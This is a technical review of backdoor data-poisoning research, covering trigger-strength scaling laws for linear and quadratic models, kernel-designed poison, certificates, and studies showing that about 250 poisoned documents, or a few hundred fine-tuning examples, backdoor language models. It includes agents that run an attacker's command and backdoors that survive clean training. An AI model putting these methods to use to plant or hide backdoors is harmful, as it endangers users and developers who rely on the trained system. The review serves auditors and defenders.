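So far the attacker has used the same trigger strength in training and at test time. This restriction makes little sense for a physical attack, where a sticker on a stop sign can only be so large but the attacker can make the trigger in the training images as strong as they like. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) fixes the test trigger and varies the training trigger. It studies regularised linear classifiers, including logistic regression, when the number of input dimensions is comparable to the number of training examples.

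They track how strongly the learned weights point along the trigger. For the squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the class signal, this alignment has the form

$$h_v(\alpha)=\frac{k_1\alpha}{k_2+k_3\alpha^2},$$

where $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ are positive and don't depend on $\alpha$. It rises at first, peaks at $\alpha=\sqrt{k_2/k_3}$, and then falls roughly as $1/\alpha$. The tilt $w_t$ in Seddik and Seddik's exact solution has the same shape. With plenty of data and no regularisation, both formulas put the peak near $A=\sqrt{2/\pi}$, which is about 14 for 1% poison.

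The squared loss produces this peak because it penalises overshooting. Logistic regression has the same peak because, once it classifies the poisoned examples with confidence, they have almost no further effect on the weights, and the alignment decays at least as fast as $\log\alpha/\alpha$.

A stronger trigger helps the attacker in Seddik and Seddik's linear model, while a very strong one hurts the attacker in Flynn and colleagues'. The results agree once we account for the test trigger. The table applies the exact linear solution with $S=1.5$ and 1% poison, first holding the test displacement at 15 and then matching it to the training displacement.

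| Training displacement $A$ | Success, test displacement fixed at 15 | Success, test displacement equal to training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 14% |
| 15 | 67% | 67% |
| 50 | 32% | 97% |
| 150 | 13% | 98% |

The tilt shrinks in the middle column with nothing to compensate for it, whereas in the last column the larger test trigger more than makes up for the smaller tilt.

Choosing the two strengths separately helps an attacker slightly. At 1% poison, the smallest test displacement that gives 90% success drops from about 25 to about 21. It still scales as $\pi^{-1/2}$, with a smaller constant.

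Flynn and colleagues also find that clean accuracy rises with the training trigger's strength. At strength zero, the poisoned examples are simply source images with wrong labels, and they pull directly against the class signal. A stronger trigger allows the classifier to fit them along a separate direction, where they interfere less. If one neglects a small term from the trigger, and the class signal lies along one of the natural axes (eigenvectors) of the noise, the accuracy is

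$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{h_\mu}{\sqrt{s_\mu^2h_\mu^2/\lVert\mu\rVert^2+\zeta}}\right),$$

where $h_\mu$ is the alignment with the class signal, $s_\mu^2$ is the noise variance in that direction, and $\zeta$ comes from estimating many weights from limited data. With unlimited data $\zeta$ is zero, $h_\mu$ cancels, and accuracy stays flat, as it nearly does in Seddik and Seddik's model. In Flynn and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example, with about one dimension for every three training images, $\zeta$ made up 19.7% of the variance of the classifier's output. Good clean accuracy is therefore no evidence against a strong training trigger.

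Raising the poison fraction increases the alignment when the training trigger is weak, but can decrease it when the trigger is strong. An auditor therefore can't assume that doubling the poison makes every attack more effective.

Flynn and colleagues checked their findings on ResNet-18, which the theory doesn't cover. They trained it to distinguish aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, using a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner as the trigger. They poisoned 5% of the data, varied the trigger's strength during training across 20 values from 0 to 1.5, and tested at strength 0.5, averaging over 25 runs. As the training strength increased, clean accuracy rose, while attack success peaked and then declined. In a separate test with both strengths at 0.5, triggers along low-variance directions were the most effective.

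The paper's theory defines the 5% poison fraction as a share of the whole training set, which would be 10% of the aeroplanes. Its description of the experiment could also mean 5% of the aeroplanes. The experiment agrees with the theory qualitatively, on one pair of classes, but it does not test the budget curve because the poison fraction stayed fixed.

### Which trigger direction costs the attacker least?

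The two papers appear to disagree about which trigger directions favor the attacker. Flynn and colleagues prove for the squared loss that the most damaging trigger of any given strength lies along the direction in which the data vary least. Seddik and Seddik write that $T$ is large when the trigger points along directions in which the data vary, so that it is "hidden in the noise", and that such a trigger requires less of the attacker.

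Their formula implies the opposite. Suppose $v$ is one of the natural axes of the noise, with variance $\sigma_v^2$ along it. Then $v^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v=1/\sigma_v^2$ and

$$T=\frac{1}{\sigma_v}.$$

$T$ is therefore largest where the variance is smallest. The attacker needs $\alpha=A/T=A\sigma_v$, so attacking along a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes a tenth of the strength needed when the standard deviation is 1. The mathematics in both papers agrees, and the sentences in Seddik and Seddik's text are wrong. Flynn and colleagues' version replaces $\Sigma^{-1}$ with $(\lambda I+\tau\Sigma)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ is the regularisation and $\tau$ is a positive constant. Regularisation limits how much the attacker gains from a direction with almost no variance, but does not change which direction is best.

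The corner pixels in the BadNets digit experiment are an extreme case. They are always dark, so their variance is close to zero, and a bright pixel there is a huge number of standard deviations from its usual value.

The mistake affects how to read Seddik and Seddik's experiments. To simulate a stealthy attacker, they put the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, where $T$ is smallest. By their own formula, this direction requires the largest $\alpha$, and a low-variance direction would need a smaller $\alpha$ at every poison fraction. The choice of direction doesn't change the exponent, because $T$ multiplies the whole curve by a constant.

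How small a trigger appears also depends on how the defender looks for it. A trigger in a low-variance direction needs less raw strength $\alpha$, which matters if the defender compares pixel values. But the displacement $A$ depends only on the poison fraction, the signal strength and the target success rate, so a defender who whitens the training data first would see the same displacement in every direction.

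### Using the kernel to search for attacks

The $\pi^{-1/2}$ law applies to an ordinary attack, in which the attacker picks images at random and adds the same trigger to all of them. An attacker who chooses the images more carefully may need far fewer. To see how few, Hayase and Oh searched for poisoned images that would make the trigger work after training. They tested each candidate with the neural tangent kernel's closed-form prediction instead of training a network.

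Their main test was a WideResNet, a type of image network, that sorted CIFAR-10 images into trucks and deer. The trigger was a faint pattern of vertical stripes. They then trained real networks on the images that the search had produced:

| Poisoned images | Designed images, kernel's prediction | Designed images, real network | Ordinary poison, real network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.2% | 11.0% | 5.9% |
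| 3 | 92.8% | 35.2% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 95.2% | 72.1% | 21.3% |
| 30 | 96.4% | 90.7% | 49.6% |

Ordinary poisoning needed 300 images to reach 89.3%, so careful design reduced the number of images needed about tenfold. An auditor who used a curve for ordinary poisoning to estimate the minimum number of images an attacker needs would overestimate it by that factor in this case.

The kernel also overestimated the attack's strength here. It predicted that one image would give 85.2% success, but the real network needed between 10 and 30 images. Seddik and Seddik warn about the opposite error. Part of the gap probably arises because the search favours images whose effect the kernel overestimates. Still, the example shows that a kernel can underestimate as well as overestimate the number of images an attack needs.

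The attack's success depends on which kernel is used to design it. Hayase and Oh's successful attack used the kernel of a network already trained on clean data. When they used the kernel at the random initial weights instead, ten designed images achieved only 11.3% on the real network, and with the infinite-width kernel they achieved 23.1%. Those designs worked against the kernel models they were made for but failed to transfer. This is a problem for lazy-regime estimates in general, because the theory describes the initial and infinite-width kernels. A kernel taken after training contains features the network has learned, so its success is little evidence that the network was lazy to begin with.

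A generic kernel can give an even worse estimate. Hayase and Oh ran their search on the Laplace kernel, a standard similarity measure that falls off with distance. Ten poisoned images gave 11% success even on the images used in the search, while a single image gave 100% with the neural tangent kernel. Both models had 93% clean accuracy. Hayase and Oh attribute the difference to the fact that a poisoned point keeps its influence on distant inputs under the neural tangent kernel. An auditor who used a Laplace kernel to estimate how many poisoned images an attack needs would conclude that a handful was harmless.

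One of Hayase and Oh's findings seems to conflict with Flynn and colleagues' result. When Hayase and Oh allowed fewer poisoned images, their search chose a weaker perturbation for each, whereas Flynn and colleagues' peak at $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ moves to stronger triggers as poison gets rarer. The likely reason is that Hayase and Oh's kernel regression has no regularisation and fits every training example exactly. If a poisoned image is almost identical to a clean one but has the opposite label, an exact fit requires the output to change very steeply between them, and the trigger exploits that steepness. A regularised classifier can instead leave a few poisoned images misclassified. Checking training data only for conspicuous alterations would miss these faint perturbations.

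The method's computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computation. This limits its practical use for auditors as much as for attackers. Hayase and Oh ran the method on two-class subsets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which are far smaller than the training set of a modern language model.

### Certificates against poisoning

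A search like Hayase and Oh's can show that an attack needs little poisoned data, but a failed search doesn't show that it needs a lot. Showing that requires a certificate, which is a proof that no change to the training data within a stated limit could alter a given prediction. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues seek such proofs in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024). Their main case is graph neural networks, which classify items, such as web pages, partly by their links to other items.

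In the lazy regime, the kernel is fixed, so the trained model is an explicit function of the training data. One can therefore try to bound how much the model changes when an attacker changes some of the training examples. Proving such a bound for an ordinary network is hopeless, because it would have to cover every possible training run on every possible poisoned dataset. A backdoor certificate must also account for the trigger that the attacker adds to the test input.

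The certificate applies to a real network only if the network is wide enough, and its training close enough to the idealised procedure, for the kernel to describe it. Otherwise it covers only the kernel model. In Hayase and Oh's ablation, the infinite-width kernel was a poor guide to their WideResNet, which suggests that the gap between the kernel model and the real network can be large. The certificate also assumes that the attacker stays within the stated limit on how many examples change and by how much. Computing it requires the training data, so a buyer who has only the finished model cannot do it.

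## How does feature learning change that cost?

To see what changes once a network learns its own features, Seddik and Seddik add one trainable nonlinear term to the linear classifier. The result is a quadratic neuron:

$$f(x)=w^{\top}x+\frac{\beta}{2}(u^{\top}x)^2+c.$$

The new term projects the input onto a direction $u$, squares the result and multiplies it by half the curvature $\beta$. If $\beta=0$, the neuron is the linear classifier again.

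In what Seddik and Seddik call the feature-learning regime, $u$ points along the trigger after whitening. They set this direction by hand, and training fits only $w$, $\beta$ and $c$. This keeps the problem solvable with exact formulas but assumes the network has already learned the right feature.

### How poison switches on a detector

Recall that $t$ is the whitened coordinate along the trigger, and that the poisoned points, labelled −1, are centred at $t=A$, where $A=\alpha T$. On clean data $t^2$ averages 1 in both classes. It carries no information about the label, so least squares sets $\beta$ to zero. Among the poisoned points $t^2$ averages $1+A^2$, and the clean classifier's output for them is too high by $(1+2S^2)/(1+S^2)$ on average. A negative $\beta$ now reduces the error. To first order, its size is the covariance of that error with $t^2/2$, divided by the variance of $t^2/2$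 on clean data, which is 1/2:

$$\beta\approx-\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{A^2/2}{1/2}\cdot\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}=-\frac{\pi}{2}A^2\,\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}.$$

A triggered test input has $t\approx A$, so the squared term changes its output by

$$\frac{\beta}{2}A^2\approx-\frac{\pi}{4}A^4\,\frac{1+2S^2}{1+S^2}.$$

This is $A^2/2$ times the shift that the linear classifier produces, or 12.5 times for a trigger five noise units long. The trigger strength counts twice in training, when it sets the curvature, and twice more at test time. To keep the effect constant while using less poison, the attacker must hold $\pi\alpha^4$ constant, which gives

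$$\alpha\propto\pi^{-1/4}.$$

A hundredfold cut in poison then needs a trigger about 3.2 times stronger, instead of ten times.

Squaring also removes the sign of $t$. When poison is rare, the linear tilt is negligible and the neuron's response to the trigger comes almost entirely from the squared term, so subtracting the trigger from an input activates the backdoor about as well as adding it. Someone inspecting such a model could find the backdoor by searching in either direction.

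As in the linear case, the first-order formula overstates the effect of a strong trigger. With $\varrho=\pi\alpha^4T^4$, the result for rare poison is

$$\text{attack success rate}=\Phi\!\left(-S+\frac{1+2S^2}{S}\cdot\frac{\varrho}{4+\varrho}\right).$$

Feature learning lets the attacker approach the ceiling with a weaker trigger, but the ceiling is the same as for the linear classifier, 98.5% when $S=1.5$. As the trigger grows, a smaller curvature is enough to fit the poisoned points, so the effect levels off.

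Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the attack either. On clean inputs the squared term adds $\beta/2$ on average, and training raises the constant $c$ by the same amount to cancel it. As with the linear classifier, accuracy changes only by order $\pi^2$.

### The two curves in numbers

For a target success rate $a$, let

$$\kappa=\frac{S\,(S+\Phi^{-1}(a))}{1+2S^2}.$$

The required strengths are then

$$\alpha_{\text{linear}}=\frac1T\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\pi}},\qquad \alpha_{\text{feature}}=\frac1T\left(\frac{4\kappa}{(1-\kappa)\pi}\right)^{1/4}.$$

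With $S=1.5$, $T=1$ and a target of 60%, $\kappa$ is 0.478:

| Poisoned share of the source class | $\alpha$, linear | $\alpha$, feature learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.1% | 43 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.01% | 135 | 13.8 | 9.8 |

An auditor who relied on the linear column at 0.01% would dismiss every trigger weaker than 135 noise units, even though a trigger of about 14 units would be enough.

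The gap looks even larger when the trigger's size is fixed and the amount of poison varies. With $\alpha=5$, the attacker must poison 7.3% of the source class for the linear classifier and 0.6% for the quadratic neuron. With $\alpha=10$, those fall to 1.8% and 0.04%.

These formulas describe the limit of very rare poison, and at 1% poison they somewhat underestimate the strength the attacker needs. Solving the neuron exactly gives a required strength of about 4.6 instead of 4.4. For a 90% target the difference is bigger, 7.7 instead of 6.0, because squaring amplifies the noise in triggered inputs, which the limit formula leaves out. The linear classifier needs 25 for the same target, so feature learning reduces the required strength about threefold there, rather than fourfold as the limit formula gives.

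The exponent −1/4 comes from the neuron squaring its input, not from feature learning itself. If the neuron cubed its input, the same first-order calculation would give a response proportional to $\pi\alpha^6$ and a budget curve of $\pi^{-1/6}$. A frozen network wide enough to represent every quadratic function could also reach $\pi^{-1/4}$, given enough data. Seddik and Seddik leave general activation functions to future work, so there is no reason yet to expect a real network to follow $\pi^{-1/4}$ in particular.

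### When the feature points only partly at the trigger

Real training would hardly align a feature with the trigger perfectly. The overlap $h=u^{\top}v$ measures the alignment and runs from 0, where the squared term plays no part, to $T$, where the two line up exactly. In between, the trigger splits into a part along the feature, which drives the detector, and a part at right angles to it, which only tilts the linear term. Seddik and Seddik combine the two in one quantity,

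$$G=2\pi\alpha^2(T^2-h^2)+\pi\alpha^4h^4,$$

and replace $\varrho$ in the success formula with $G$. This is exact at both ends and within 10–30% of the exact answer in the middle.

The detector becomes the cheaper route for the attacker at roughly

$$h\approx T\pi^{1/4}.$$

That is 32% of full overlap at 1% poison and 10% at 0.01% poison, so weaker alignment is enough when poison is rarer. But the crossover is gradual. At 0.01% poison and a 60% target, the required strength falls from 135 with no overlap to about 108 at the crossover, about 65 at an overlap of 0.2, about 27 at 0.5, and 13.8 at full overlap. Seddik and Seddik advise auditors who can't inspect the learned direction to assume that the route that needs less strength is open, which seems right given how low the threshold is.

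An experiment with $S=1.5$ and 10% poison tested whether training would find the direction on its own, by letting Adam, a standard optimiser, adjust $u$ along with everything else. The learned direction had 95% of the maximum overlap for a trigger of 4 noise units and 64% for one of 16. Its attack success rate was within 0.03 of the best that any direction could give, even though training minimised ordinary prediction error rather than optimising for the attack.

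This is encouraging for the theory, but 10% is a lot of poison. At that fraction the crossover is at 56% overlap, so the 64% result is only just above it, although Seddik and Seddik describe it as far above. They also minimised the loss over an infinite population, so their result does not show what happens when a finite dataset contains only a handful of poisoned points. In their model, the squared term does not help separate the clean classes, so the clean task does not compete with the trigger for $u$. In an ordinary network the same neurons also have to learn the clean task. A large network has spare neurons, so I don't expect competition to block the attack, but it could change how much poison the attack needs.

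### What the experiments test

Seddik and Seddik tested the quadratic neuron and the linear classifier on synthetic data and on three pairs of image classes: handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For poison fractions from 1% to 36% of the source class, they searched for the trigger strength that reached 60% or 90% success, then fitted a straight line to trigger strength against poison fraction on logarithmic axes. On all four datasets, the slopes were about −1/4 for the quadratic neuron and −1/2 for the linear classifier. They report only these rounded values, without error bars.

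This agreement is limited evidence. As in the linear results, the "image" points are draws from fitted Gaussians. Seddik and Seddik also computed $u$ from the true trigger, so these runs don't test whether a model learns the feature. The tenfold advantage is at 0.01% poison, which is two orders of magnitude below the smallest fraction they tried.

They also report success rates at fixed settings. At 1% poison, with the quadratic neuron first and the linear classifier second, these were:

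| Data | Clean accuracy | Success, $\alpha=1$ | Success, $\alpha=3$ | Success, $\alpha=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% / 93% | 8% / 8% | 30% / 14% | 70% / 33% |
| MNIST | 97% / 85% | 97% / 15% | 99% / 28% | 100% / 59% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% / 94% | 95% / 7% | 99% / 10% | 99% / 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 71–72% / 66% | 53% / 33% | 97% / 28% | 99% / 42% |

Seddik and Seddik highlight the MNIST figures at $\alpha=1$, but the two models there differ by 12 points in clean accuracy. Their theory rules out this gap, because the best possible classifier for Gaussian classes with a shared covariance is linear, and a squared term along a hidden trigger adds no information about clean inputs. Something besides the squared term must have differed between the two models, and the paper doesn't explain what.

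The success rates are another reason to consider the image rows poor evidence for how much the squared term contributes. Both models should have the same $T$, since they have the same data and trigger. But solving the rare-poison formulas for $T$, with $S$ taken from each model's clean accuracy, gives at least 7 for the quadratic neuron's 97% success rate on MNIST and between 2 and 3 for most of the linear classifier's MNIST results.

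The synthetic row is a fairer comparison because clean accuracy matches. The quadratic neuron roughly doubles the success rate at strengths 3 and 5, but its advantage shrinks as poison becomes more common. At 5% poison and strength 5, it succeeds 92% of the time, against 74% for the linear classifier. At strength 1 it has no advantage, and at 5% poison the linear classifier succeeds more often, 12% against 10%. That difference may be noise, but it contradicts the statement that success is uniformly higher with feature learning.

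Seddik and Seddik also trained an actual network twice, once with frozen features and once with feature learning. The network that learned features needed a weaker trigger at every poison fraction, on all four datasets. This experiment is the most relevant in the paper but the least documented. They don't give the network's architecture or width, or explain how they kept its features frozen. They also fit no slope to the curves, so the experiment supports the direction of the effect but not the exponent.

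### Earlier evidence that complexity matters

Cinà and colleagues had already found that more flexible models learn backdoors more readily. They add the poisoned examples gradually, by raising their weight in the training loss from 0 to 1. The "backdoor learning curve" shows how the loss on triggered test inputs falls as this weight rises. A steep initial fall means the model learns the backdoor quickly.

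Strong regularisation flattened the curve for simple classifiers such as logistic regression and support vector machines. Some settings gave high clean accuracy while the backdoor mostly failed, but fewer did so when the trigger was larger or more visible. Some of the support vector machines used a radial kernel, which amounts to a fixed set of nonlinear features, and these also learned backdoors easily when the kernel was flexible enough. This supports the earlier point that a lazy model need not behave like a linear one.

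Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two image networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on ten classes of photographs. Here the poison fraction is a share of the whole training set, and the slope is their estimate of the curve's initial steepness, rescaled so that 1 is the maximum:

| Network and passes through the data | Success, 5% poison | Success, 15% poison | Slope, 5% poison | Slope, 15% poison |
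|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 10 | 42% | 88% | 0.9955 | 0.9955 |
| ResNet-18, 50 | 53% | 89% | 0.9986 | 0.9987 |
| ResNet-50, 10 | 72% | 94% | 0.9965 | 0.9966 |
| ResNet-50, 50 | 81% | 95% | 0.9992 | 0.9992 |

The larger network and the one trained for longer were more vulnerable, with the biggest differences at the lower poison fraction. This fits Seddik and Seddik's account, since greater size and longer training both give a network more opportunity to form a trigger detector. But size and training time affect much besides feature learning, and both networks had learned features from other photographs before the experiment. There was also no network with frozen features for comparison.

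The slope is a poor proxy for vulnerability in these networks, though it appeals to auditors because they can compute it for simple classifiers without retraining on the poisoned data. Tripling the poison more than doubled the attack's success rate on ResNet-18 after 10 passes but left the slope unchanged to four decimal places. The slope also ranks ResNet-18 after 50 passes as more vulnerable than ResNet-50 after 10, while the success rates at both poison fractions give the opposite ranking. The slope works badly partly because the rescaling squeezes all steep slopes into a narrow band just below 1.

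### Do existing audits assume lazy learners?

As examples of estimates that assume lazy learners, Seddik and Seddik cite two papers. Neither fits the description.

The first is by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, who propose a way for someone to prove that they really trained a model. The trainer keeps a log of intermediate weights and data batches, and a verifier re-runs some of the steps. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log as

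$$d\big(\theta_{i+1},\,g(\theta_i,\hat x_i)\big)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\theta_i$ are the logged weights, $\hat x_i$ is the data for that step, $g$ is the training update, $d$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for hardware noise. The condition compares each step with the one before it, so the weights may travel as far from their starting point as they like. To save computation, the verifier can concentrate on the largest updates, as Jia and colleagues explain in a poster on the method. They state that they assume deep learning models, and their purpose is to settle ownership disputes and check outsourced training. What the log establishes is that the computation took place, which is a different matter from how strong a trigger an attacker needs.

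The second is by Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. Their attacker may replace a fraction $\eta$ of the training examples with anything, and wants the model to get one particular test input wrong. They prove that when some classifier in the class under study fits the clean data perfectly, the lowest error any learner can guarantee is proportional to $\eta d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. The result covers any class with a finite VC dimension, and the paper uses linear classifiers only as an example.

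The learner that achieves this error works by voting. Suppose there are 100,000 training examples and the attacker can replace 0.1% of them, or 100. The learner splits the data into 700 groups of about 143, trains a separate model on each and takes the majority answer. The attacker can affect at most 100 groups, so if more than 450 of the 700 models agree on an answer, no attack within the limit can change it. This is true however the individual models learn. They could be deep networks, although a deep network trained on only 143 examples would not be very accurate.

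Unlike the kernel certificates, this guarantee doesn't depend on the lazy regime. It also holds for any single input, including one that already carries a trigger. But Hanneke and colleagues don't include trigger strength in their analysis, so it doesn't give a budget curve. The error bound is also of little use for large networks. With a VC dimension $d$ of a million and a poisoned fraction $\eta$ of 0.01%, $\eta d$ is 100, and an error rate can't exceed 1.

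Hayase and Oh's kernel method rests on a lazy approximation, but they used it to design attacks, not to audit models. So when Seddik and Seddik claim that linear estimates mislead audits, they are warning about a mistake auditors could make, and they don't show that anyone is making it. The warning still matters because overestimating the attacker's cost was the more damaging error in the audit game.

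### From a fraction to a number of examples

Under Seddik and Seddik's law, an attacker with a fixed trigger strength must poison a fixed fraction of the data, so the number of poisoned examples must grow in proportion to the dataset. Souly and colleagues found instead that the number of malicious documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grow. The law doesn't predict this, although Seddik and Seddik also present the law as the finding's theoretical counterpart. If the attacker keeps the number constant while the dataset grows tenfold, the trigger has to become about 1.8 times stronger, compared with 3.2 times under the linear law. Feature learning therefore brings the theory closer to the finding.

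## How much poisoned data does a large language model need?

Researchers used to report the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training data. Zhang and colleagues, for example, showed in 2024 that an attacker who controls 0.1% of the pretraining text can plant several kinds of backdoor. Reporting a percentage makes large models look safer, because developers train them on more text. A common rule is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which means 12 billion tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 260 billion for one with 13 billion. If each poisoned document has 1,680 tokens, 0.1% of the training data is about 7,000 documents for the smaller model and 155,000 for the larger one.

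Zhang and colleagues showed that poisoning 0.1% of the training data was enough, but a smaller share might also have worked. Because they trained models of every size on the same amount of text, their experiment could not separate the effect of the share of poisoned data from the effect of the number of poisoned documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while their share of the training data fell.

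### Seventy-two pretrained models

The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of data. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data for each of these eight combinations of model size and data amount, and repeated every run with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

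Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then random tokens. A model with the backdoor writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, so it rises sharply when text becomes random. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

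Models of every size finished training with an increase of more than 200 when the data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack never worked with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model. The backdoor emerged at a similar point in training at every size, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

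The threshold lay somewhere between 100 and 250 documents at each model size, so a "near-constant" threshold could still have grown by a factor of up to 2.5. The experiment does rule out a fixed percentage, which would have meant growth by a factor of about 22.

It is harder to say why the number stayed so stable, because model size and clean data grew together. Larger models learn more from each example, which might offset the dilution. The runs on half and double the data separate the two effects, but only over a fourfold range. There is some independent evidence that size helps the attacker. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models to work as command-line agents. The backdoor was meant to make the models run a command of the attacker's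 choosing. With their more effective trigger, the model with 0.6 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 13% of prompts, compared with 52% for the 1.7 billion model and 93% for the 4 billion model.

An attacker needs the same number of poisoned documents however large the dataset is, so anyone who checks training data by reading a random sample has to read more as the dataset grows. If clean documents are about as long as poisoned ones, an inspector would have to read about 86,000 documents from the smallest model's data to have a 95% chance of coming across at least one of the 250 poisoned ones, and about 1.9 million from the largest model's.

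### Other behaviours and fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German, because gibberish is a crude target. To save computation, they resumed training from published intermediate checkpoints of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Runs that had seen the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates, even though those with a lower share had seen far more clean text.

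In a further test, the researchers took three checkpoints from Pythia's training, about a quarter of the way through, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each on only poisoned batches. With the same learning rate, the attack reached a high success rate on all three after four batches. The amount of clean text a model had already been trained on made no visible difference. However, four batches contain about 4,000 examples, so the figure of 250 does not apply in every setting.

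In the fine-tuning experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger came after the request. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended largely on the number of poisoned examples. The model stayed the same, so its size can't explain this result. But the added clean data were all harmless instructions. There were always as many refusals of harmful requests, which presumably compete most directly with the backdoor, as poisoned examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when a developer adds many more refusals.

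Results were similar for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. Teaching it to switch to German with over 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate mattered much more. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

### Does clean training remove the backdoor?

When Souly and colleagues continued to train the poisoned Pythia models on clean text alone, the attack's success rate fell slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop took much more training than the last. The speed of the decline depended on how the poison had been mixed into the batches, but they tried only three mixtures, and the ranking of two of them reversed along the way. Clean data had a larger effect in fine-tuning, where 100,000 clean examples brought the success rate close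 to zero when all the poisoned examples came first.

Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked fastest. The researchers fine-tuned the German-switching models on German questions with English answers. For GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 such examples cut the success rate to below 30%, and for Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. A defender who doesn't know the planted behaviour can't target the examples this precisely.

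Hu and colleagues showed that a backdoor in an agent can survive training that doesn't target it. After pretraining, they trained their models in three clean stages: supervised fine-tuning on instructions and terminal tasks, training on human preferences about safety, and reinforcement learning on terminal tasks. In the largest model, the more effective trigger had a success rate of 30% straight after pretraining, 92% after fine-tuning and 93% at the end. The rate was low at first because the model had not yet learned the chat format the agent uses. An audit of the pretrained model alone could therefore underestimate the backdoor in the finished product.

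### Comparison with the two scaling laws

The 13-billion-parameter model had about 20 times as much clean data as the 600-million-parameter model and the same number of poisoned documents. Under the inverse-square-root law for linear models, its trigger would have to be $\sqrt{20}\approx4.5$ times as strong to work equally well. Under the feature-learning law, the factor is $20^{1/4}\approx2.1$. In the experiment, the trigger had the same strength for every model and worked about equally well. Feature learning explains part of the difference between linear theory and language models, but both laws still predict that more clean data requires a stronger trigger.

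The mismatch looks worse in terms of document counts, because the strength of a phrase can't be adjusted. With $\alpha$ fixed, the number of poisoned documents needed grows in proportion to the training data under both laws, so if 250 documents were just enough for the smallest model, the largest would need about 5,400.

Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning results are even further from proportional growth. For the Llama runs they fitted the formula

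$$\text{attack success rate}=0.86\,n^{-0.86^{k}},$$

where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, 50% success takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. Either scaling law would multiply the number by 100. The researchers caution that many other formulas would fit the same points, so the exact form means little outside the range they tested.

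These comparisons use only ratios because $\pi$ in Seddik and Seddik's model is a share of one class rather than a share of tokens. A language model, which predicts the next token, has no such class. Putting 0.00016% into the formulas would give a required strength of about 1,070 noise units for the linear classifier and 39 for the quadratic neuron (for $S=1.5$, $T=1$ and 60% success), but it is unclear what a noise unit would be for a phrase. The ratios are safer because they assume only that the true $\pi$, however defined, shrinks in proportion to the share of tokens.

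The mismatch plausibly arises because the theory assumes clean data that vary along the trigger direction. Any weight the model puts on the trigger then causes errors on clean examples, and those errors count more as the number of clean examples grows. A trigger string that never occurs in clean text causes no such errors. Clean data have no variance along such a trigger, as with the corner pixels in BadNets, so $T$ is infinite and both laws permit a backdoor at any poison fraction.

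In that case, the number of training updates that involve the trigger may limit the attack. Souly and colleagues suggest something similar to explain why the attack needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them. The effect of the learning rate is also consistent with this, since the model needs more updates when each one is smaller. This is still a conjecture, and the backdoor decays slowly under clean training, which shows that clean text interferes with it to some extent.

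### The number depends on the attack

Several studies support the claim that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but they find very different numbers. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to add a hidden malicious tool call once the date in its instructions reached 2026. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes models that learned to answer Michael in German but not to answer control prompts in German. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports on a classifier built by training a small adapter. The table compares their thresholds with two from Souly and colleagues.

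| Model and training | Planted behaviour | Poisoned examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million to 13 billion parameters, pretraining | gibberish | between 100 and 250 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuning | switching to German | 50 to 90 for over 80% success |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | hidden tool call | at least 750, often about 1,000, for 90% success |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuning with 100,000 clean examples | answering Michael in German | between 400 and 500 |
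| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, small adapter | wrong classification | 23 for over 90% success |

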